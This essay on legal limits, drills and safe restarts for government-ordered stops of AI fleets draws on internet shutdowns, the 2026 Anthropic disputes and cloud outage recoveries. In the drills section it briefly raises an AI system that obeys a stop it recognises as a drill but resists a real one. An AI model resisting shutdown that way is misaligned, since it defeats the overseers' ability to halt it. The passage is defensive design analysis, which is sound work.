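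Rosson and Anthonio found that 70 of the internet shutdowns in 2025 coincided with grave abuses such as killings or torture. This doesn't prove that officials meant to hide the abuses, because a government facing unrest may cut access and commit abuses for separate reasons. Whatever the intent, residents of Tamu, Myanmar, learned to run for their shelters when the phone signal dropped, because air strikes tended to follow.

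The US federal government wrote Standard Operating Procedure 303 after an earlier shutdown had gone badly. It sets out how officials and phone companies should shut down and restore mobile networks in a national crisis, for example to prevent someone from detonating a bomb by phone. In August 2011, San Francisco's transit agency, BART, cut mobile service in several stations for three hours during a protest over a police shooting. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* notes the supposition that BART used the procedure, but this is unproven. If BART acted on its own, even careful conditions in the federal procedure would have made no difference.

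The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued to see the procedure. It won in the trial court, but the appeals court ruled in 2015 that the government could withhold much of the text, and perhaps all of it, because publication might endanger lives (Justia, *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS*, 2015). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016 (EPIC, 2016). EPIC also argued that cutting mobile service creates safety risks. For example, a passenger who has a heart attack on a platform without a signal can't call an ambulance.

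Governments can have some of the same motives for halting an AI system as for cutting off the internet, although halting a taxi fleet mainly strands people rather than stopping them from communicating. An official who can order robotaxis away from a fire can also keep them off the streets around a rally, and a government that blocks messaging apps before an election might want to halt a chatbot that answers questions about the candidates.

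### Limiting the grounds and the duration

Legislators can write limits into a stop power, but each limit also makes some justified stops slower or impossible. The cases above provide a rough test of the main limits.

The wording of the grounds made a large difference in the Anthropic litigation. The law in the California case concerns what "an adversary" may do to sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case refers to "any person", and the majority read its verb "manipulate" to require no hostile purpose. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under its narrower definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the broader reading turns an ordinary licence condition into a security risk. CCIA, an industry association, supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is sound because almost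 any supplier can "manipulate" its product in that sense.

Narrow grounds for a shutdown may not cover a danger that legislators didn't foresee. A law that allows shutdown only for sabotage, for instance, wouldn't cover a taxi fleet that has begun to misread red lights because of an accidental fault. A law that required physical danger, or a specified amount of damage, would cover that fault and still exclude a dispute over contract terms. Officials will sometimes have to act before they can show how much damage is likely, so the law could accept weaker evidence for the first day of a shutdown.

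Published reasons would have helped most in the Fable case. Anthropic had to work out what the government objected to, which must have delayed a fix. Vague scope also does damage. Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but government lawyers later told a court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors who believed the announcement may have dropped Claude unnecessarily.

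If the government publishes the details of a working jailbreak, attackers can use it. Officials could instead publish the order's legal ground, scope and end date immediately, give the technical evidence to the company in confidence, and release it to everyone once the flaw is fixed. Until then, the company will know more than the public and may describe the evidence in the way that suits it.

An expiry date forces officials to review an order. If the Fable order had lapsed every 72 hours, the department would have had to renew it in writing at least five times before it ended. For each renewal, an official using the stop as leverage would have had to sign a false, or at least evasive, statement.

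A stop order that expires unless renewed can end by accident while the stop is still justified. Suppose a dangerous fleet must stay halted for 30 days, which takes nine renewals, and each renewal has a 1% chance of failing. The chance of a lapse is then 1 − 0.99⁹, or almost 9%. A warning two days before each deadline would reduce the risk of an accidental restart, as would requiring the operator to get a named engineer's approval to restart after a lapse.

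### Courts, dependants and approvals

Courts have been too slow to protect anyone who depends on a halted fleet. Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March. The California court took 17 days to issue a provisional block, and the court in Washington took 30 days to refuse one, according to dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Fable episode lasted 18 days, and some services can't be down for more than an hour.

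A duty judge could review each stop order within 24 hours. A judge working that fast would see mostly the government's evidence and would probably defer to the government on national security. When the court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, it weighed wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A judge making such a comparison would not consider harm to the product's users unless somebody raised it. The court later held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and had not changed the decision. That reasoning suits a procurement dispute better than a fleet stop, which may do most of its damage before anyone can respond.

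Dependants therefore need their own way to appeal. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act gives that right only to the company, and the customer with Canadian employees had to bring a federal lawsuit. A simpler process could attract more appeals than can be heard quickly. If 5,000 customers appeal and a panel can decide 20 cases a day, the last one waits 250 days. Limiting urgent appeals to services that registered a critical need beforehand, and have had it independently checked, would reduce the number. But it would exclude dependants who didn't know they relied on the system, and the company could encourage its registered customers to appeal to keep a dangerous product running.

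Requiring extra approvals helps only if the approvers can refuse. Suppose each of two officials would approve an abusive order half the time. If they decide independently, both approve it a quarter of the time. If they report to the same minister and their decisions have a correlation of 0.8, both approve it 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 45% of the time, so the second official blocks only a tenth of the abusive orders that the first approves.

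The supply-chain designation shows how this can happen. The law in the California case required Hegseth to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress, but these requirements didn't slow him down. He had a joint recommendation from two senior officials and made the written finding. His letters to Congress did not describe any other measures he had considered, and the California court found none in the rest of the record. The government conceded in that case that it had made procedural errors. The court in Washington, however, accepted that he could prefer "a clean break" to a long inquiry into every use of the model.

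An approver from outside the government, such as a judge or a standing panel of engineers, would be more independent but harder to reach at night. One official could therefore be allowed to order a short stop alone, say for up to six hours, with outside approval required for anything longer. Even a six-hour stop could be abused on election day, so the official would still need outside approval to stop services that people use mainly to communicate or get information, unless lives are in immediate danger.

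### Protected services and public logs

Some services could be exempt from a general stop, or keep running until their fallback has started. The Commerce Department did something similar when it let selected organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. If a list of exempt organisations had existed on 12 June, they might have kept their access throughout. But an allowlist leaves its members running a possibly faulty system and makes them a target for attackers. Whoever writes the list can also use it to reward friends, since a company that keeps its AI while its competitors lose theirs has a large advantage. Publishing the criteria for inclusion, even if some names are withheld, would make favouritism easier to spot.

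A public log would record who ordered each stop, under what power, what it covered and when it ended. It can't prevent the first abuse, but it can help people notice a pattern, such as stops that always fall on the eve of a protest. Without such a log, the public may not get this information from the government. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025. In the Fable case, the public learned the terms of the order from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the order is described. A log entry can also alert an intruder that officials have noticed something, so they may sometimes have to delay publishing it. A fixed limit on the delay, perhaps 14 days, would keep them from using secrecy to avoid the log.

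The law should also protect the company's right to announce that it has received an order. The government would lose some control over timing, but without an announcement, customers may be unable to tell a government order from an ordinary outage.

### Whether building the switch creates the temptation

Some people would object that none of these limits is as safe as having no switch. Officials will stop a service only for something important if it takes weeks of argument with a company, but if it takes one message, they may do it for an exam, which is a recurring reason for internet shutdowns. Access Now has recorded shutdowns in 100 countries since 2016, seven of them for the first time in 2025. These figures can't separate the effect of having the means from the effect of more wars and protests, but the worry doesn't depend on them, because people usually do something more often when it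 is easier. A switch also outlasts the government that built it, and the next government may be less scrupulous.

Leaving out a shutdown switch doesn't remove the power to stop AI systems, because governments already do so with blunter tools. In June 2026 the US government used an export law to get Fable 5 withdrawn worldwide within hours, though no American law had been written for shutting down an AI model. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had used procurement law to exclude Claude from its systems, and other agencies had dropped it because the president told them to. Without a switch, officials rely on laws whose limits were designed for other problems, and operators carry out orders with whatever crude controls they have.

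The reply makes a persuasive case for a procedure, but it assumes that officials would use the new power instead of the old ones, and nothing requires them to. If a shutdown law requires published reasons and review by a judge within a day, an official who wants to avoid both can still send an export-control letter. Congress could close this gap by making the new law the only way to order a stop to an AI system it covers. But the government would then have no quick way to act in an emergency that fell just outside the law's definitions.

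More precise switches also make abuse more tempting in one respect. Because Anthropic could not separate its users, the June order cut off American companies too, which gave them a reason to complain. If the company could have disconnected only foreigners, the order would have done less harm, but it might have lasted longer because the people affected would have had little influence in Washington. The same control would also let an official ask the company to cut off a single newspaper or campaign group. Precision is still worth having for a fleet that is dangerous to stop, because a total stop is certain to cause harm, while abuse is only possible. But an order aimed at named users should need stronger reasons than one aimed at a faulty function, even though it affects fewer people.

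A company can also build the shutdown system without giving any official direct access to it. An official who wants to stop the fleet must then send an order to the company, whose staff can ask for the legal basis, warn the hospitals and tell the public. This takes perhaps an hour longer than pressing a button in a government office. If a fault is killing people every minute, the operator should already have stopped the fleet on its own authority. The delay is acceptable for most other stops because it means somebody outside the government has to read the order first.

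## Testing the stop and restarting the fleet

A company that promises to halt its fleet within minutes of an order needs evidence that it can do so and that it can start the fleet again. The AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives provides for compliance checks after an order but doesn't require a drill beforehand. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) comes closer by seeking advice on continual independent checks. Colgan and colleagues complain more generally that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

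### From a desk exercise to a surprise drill

Drills should start small, because an untested stop command may do damage the first time it is used. The first drill is a desk exercise that doesn't stop any units. The people who would be on duty work through an invented incident and say whom they would call, which keys they would use and where those keys are. Next, staff halt a single unit and repeat this for every kind of unit and task, since Cloudflare's kill switch crashed when staff used it on a kind of rule they had never tried it on. Then they halt one region at a quiet hour. The last drill is held on a date the staff on duty don't know.

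Meta (2026) followed a similar order when it tested the sudden loss of all power to a data-centre region. Engineers began with regions not yet in service and "shadow" copies of live ones. They then cut power to the newest and smallest live regions, and finally to large ones. They took no protective steps beforehand and waited as long as they would in a real incident before isolating the region.

Meta had been running drills for years by then. AIwire's *Facebook and Natural Disasters* (2016) reports a talk by Jay Parikh, then Facebook's head of engineering and infrastructure, who said the drills began in 2014, after Hurricane Sandy had nearly disrupted the company's data centres. In the early drills, "all hell broke loose" as engineers tried to shift traffic elsewhere. Users didn't notice, which Parikh credited to tools the team had built beforehand.

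The company's staff shouldn't know the date of a surprise drill, but some of those who depend on the fleet should, such as a hospital that hasn't yet shown that its fallback works. Staff also need an agreed phrase that means a real emergency has begun during the drill.

### What to measure

Suppose a company runs scheduling agents for 200 hospitals and halts 1,000 agents at 20 of those hospitals on a Sunday afternoon. The results below are invented.

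| Measure | Result | What staff learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last agent halted | 47 minutes, although 98% halted within 20 seconds | Two agents ignored the order until staff found them |
| Agents that never confirmed | 12, or 1.2% | Ten no longer existed; the other two were still offering shifts |
| Agents that reached a safe state | 97% | Most of the rest had released a nurse without finding a replacement |
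| Tasks left to reconcile | 45 | Staff needed three hours to sort them out |
| Time until fallbacks carried the load | 70 minutes | An intensive care ward can wait only 60 |

The average halting time would look excellent here, even though two agents kept working. The time until the fallbacks can handle the workload probably matters most to the wards. The fallbacks reach that point when duty managers fill shifts as fast as nurses call in sick, which may be long after the first manager picks up a telephone.

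### What a drill cannot show

If all 1,000 agents halt in a drill, the company has good evidence about individual agents but has tested the command only once. Even after ten successful drills, the command's true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Halting a fleet that many times is impractical, so much of the evidence has to come from testing parts that staff can check daily without stopping anything, such as the keys and the network path.

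Small drills also reveal little about overload. In the earlier example, halting 3,000 taxis led to 75,000 car-hours of waiting for the recovery crew, but halting 150 would lead to only about 188. Twenty of these small drills would together do a twentieth of the harm of one full stop, but none would produce a queue that lasts two days. A simulation or a joint exercise with the city is a better way to test for overload.

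Phones and traffic lights usually work during a drill on a quiet Sunday, but they may fail in a real emergency. As of June 2026, Meta's power-loss drills had mostly tested storage and databases, and the company was still preparing to test regions that serve live users. Drills can also mislead because an AI system that would resist a real stop might obey one it recognised as a drill. Testers can partly address this by including dummy agents programmed to ignore the order to stop, which shows whether the outside controls work without the agents' cooperation.

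To limit the damage from its drills, Meta decided in advance that it would not accept the loss of stored data, permanent damage to its buildings' equipment, or lasting effects outside the region. It tolerated brief errors and a set number of failed server racks. For the hospital fleet, the unacceptable results might be a ward below its minimum staffing or an unfinished swap that nobody can trace. Someone with no part in running the drill should be able to end it as soon as one of these looks likely. Ending the drill only helps if the agents restart properly, so staff should test the restart on one agent before they halt a thousand.

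### Why restarting is a separate hazard

Parikh said that taking down a Facebook region was fast, but restoring it was much harder and involved hundreds of tasks. His teams timed and graded themselves on it.

The practice proved useful on 4 October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), a command issued during routine maintenance accidentally disconnected all the company's data centres. The smaller sites that tell users' devices where to find Facebook then withdrew from the internet, because each had a rule to do so if it lost contact with the data centres. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where security slowed them down.

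After restoring the network, Facebook's engineers feared that switching everything on at once would cause a surge in traffic and new crashes. Individual data centres had also reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of that demand could have put electrical systems at risk. The engineers used what they had learned from earlier drills to increase the load carefully, and the services came back without another systemwide failure. No drill had simulated the loss of the whole network, so drills can apparently help with a restart even after a kind of failure they didn't cover. However, this is Facebook's judgement of its own drills, and there is no way to check how the restart would have gone without them.

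Amazon had more trouble in October 2025. After AWS restored its database at 2:25 a.m., the program that manages its physical servers began renewing their leases, but there were so many servers that leases timed out before the program could finish. It queued more attempts and made no progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. The leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

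A second backlog then formed in the system that sends network settings to new servers. Automatic health checks marked servers as faulty when their settings hadn't arrived, and working equipment was taken out of service until engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. They began lifting the limits on incoming work at 11:23 a.m., and customers could start new servers normally at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the database recovered.

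Google's outage in June 2025 followed a similar course. Within 40 minutes, engineers had finished rolling out a "red-button" that disabled the faulty code, according to Google's report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced. But in some large regions the restarting programs overloaded a database they all used, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* says this took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve. Google had not made the programs wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts, which would have spread out the load.

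*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses the term metastable failure for a temporary failure whose effect persists after the cause has gone. In a small example from *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), a server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend a request if they get no answer within four steps. If a brief surge leaves more than 140 requests waiting, new ones take longer than four steps and clients start resending them. If clients resend each request once, the server receives 60 requests per step, so the queue keeps growing after the surge is over.

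An earlier study, which *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises, examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. The failures lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours. The researchers chose only metastable failures, so the figures don't measure how often a restart goes wrong. The durations suggest that an operator shouldn't assume a queue will clear by itself.

Stopping a fleet can also disable the services needed to restart it. Meta found that its shutdown signal switched off the services that send the signal, so other services never received it and were left running with nothing to manage them. The company now lets those control services ignore shutdown signals about power. It also found that services could depend on each other in a circle, so that none could start first, and it built a separate recovery kit to solve this. A fleet has the same problem if engineers need a login service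 to restart it and that service runs on the servers they halted.

### An illustrative backlog

Suppose the hospital agents are down for three hours while requests keep arriving at the normal rate. They return to a backlog of three hours' normal work. If they can process requests 25% faster than new ones arrive, clearing the backlog takes 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12 hours. If they can process them only 10% faster, it takes 30 hours.

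A cautious restart takes even longer. If the agents run at half the normal rate for the first hour and at the normal rate for the second, the backlog grows to 3.5 hours' work. Clearing it at full capacity takes another 14 hours, for a total of 16. If the hospitals also resend every unanswered request, the original backlog doubles and takes 24 hours to clear, even without the slow start.

Staff can shorten the 12 hours by deleting requests that no longer matter. If duty managers have already filled half of the waiting shifts by hand, deleting the requests for those shifts cuts the time to six hours. Deleting them also stops the agents from booking a second nurse for the same shift, which is the more serious problem.

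If the agents take requests in order of arrival, one that arrives just after the restart waits 2.4 hours. They should instead take urgent requests first, so that a ward that needs a nurse tonight goes ahead of a clinic planning next week. AWS similarly held back background jobs during its recovery to favour requests that needed a quick answer.

### Conditions for return

Staff should find or contain the cause of the stop before restarting the fleet. When automation broke its database, AWS contained the problem by running the database with that automation switched off worldwide until it could fix the fault. Containment is a reasonable standard when finding the cause could take weeks, provided someone can explain why the fault can't recur in the meantime.

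Engineers should then test the fix on a small share of the fleet, for long enough to see the fault if it is still there. If the fault affects one task in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tasks. It therefore makes more sense to measure the trial in tasks than in hours, and to include the kind of task that went wrong.

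A named person should approve the fleet's return to service after checking that the units have current information. A taxi needs today's road closures, and a scheduling agent has to reread the rota rather than rely on its saved copy.

The operator can then raise the limits in steps, for example to 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of normal work, and go back a step if errors or queues grow. The US government similarly let selected partners use Mythos 5 before it restored general access to Anthropic's models. A taxi company should also keep the number of moving cars below what its remote staff can support. The fallbacks need to stay ready until the last step has been stable for a while, because people tend to go home once the service appears to be back.

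### Cruise's attempted return

Cruise planned a staged return after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. It began in Phoenix in April 2024, with people driving the cars manually to map the roads and no public passengers on board. Cruise (2024) said the next stage would be autonomous driving with a safety driver at the wheel, followed eventually by driverless service in cooperation with a city. The company had also replaced its leadership, hired a chief safety officer and started revising its incident response.

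The second stage started in May. Cruise (2024) announced plans to expand from Phoenix to six neighbouring cities, "measured against predetermined safety benchmarks", but did not say what the benchmarks were, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the cars had met them. By 11 June, supervised driving had also begun in Dallas, and people were driving cars manually in Houston.

Driverless service never resumed. On 10 December 2024, General Motors, which owned Cruise, announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing increased competition and the time and money needed for growth, according to Fortune (2024). Until then, GM executives had said repeatedly for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon be back, according to Mathews (2024).

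The plan met several of the conditions above, but it ended too early to show whether its stages would have caught a remaining fault. It also showed that a company has to pay for a careful return while the service earns little or nothing. Anyone who depends on a fleet should plan for the possibility that a temporary stop becomes permanent, even if the operator expects to return.

### Who should end a stop

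The person who ordered the stop knows why, and may have evidence nobody else has seen. But they may also be slow to admit a false alarm, or fear being blamed if the fault comes back after a restart.

Suppose a recurrence would do £1 million of harm, and each day without the fleet does £40,000 of harm to the people who depend on it. Another day of testing would lower the chance of a recurrence from 10% to 4%. That would prevent £60,000 of expected harm, so the fleet should stay halted. A second day would lower the chance only from 4% to 3%, preventing £10,000 of expected harm, so the fleet should return after the first. An official who expects blame for all of the harm from a recurrence but only a tenth of the harm from the stop would weigh £10,000 against £4,000 for the second day and keep the fleet halted. An operator that loses £20,000 a day in revenue and expects to pay for a tenth of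 the harm from a recurrence would weigh £6,000 against £20,000 for the first day and restart without either day of testing. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why neither the official nor the operator should decide alone.

It would be better for the person who orders the stop to write down the conditions for restarting the fleet, and for someone else to decide whether those conditions hold. The person who ordered the stop can object, but has to give reasons within a fixed time. If the stop was an obvious false alarm, that person should be able to cancel it immediately for units that can restart safely.

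Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary who gave an order also rules on requests to reconsider it, subject to court review. The bill sets no test for when a shutdown should end. Congress could require the Secretary to state in the order the conditions for returning to service, and let an independent body judge whether the company has met them. California is setting up a scheme to certify independent organisations that review AI systems for safety risks, and a certified organisation might be able to do this work. But the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for applicants.

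Two authorities may also have stopped the same fleet. The Robot Report explains that California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and the company separately paused its operations nationwide. Cruise could end its own pause and restart in Phoenix, but its permits in San Francisco would remain suspended. An operator should keep a list of every stop order in force, the area it covers and who can lift it, so that nobody restarts a car while another order still applies to it.
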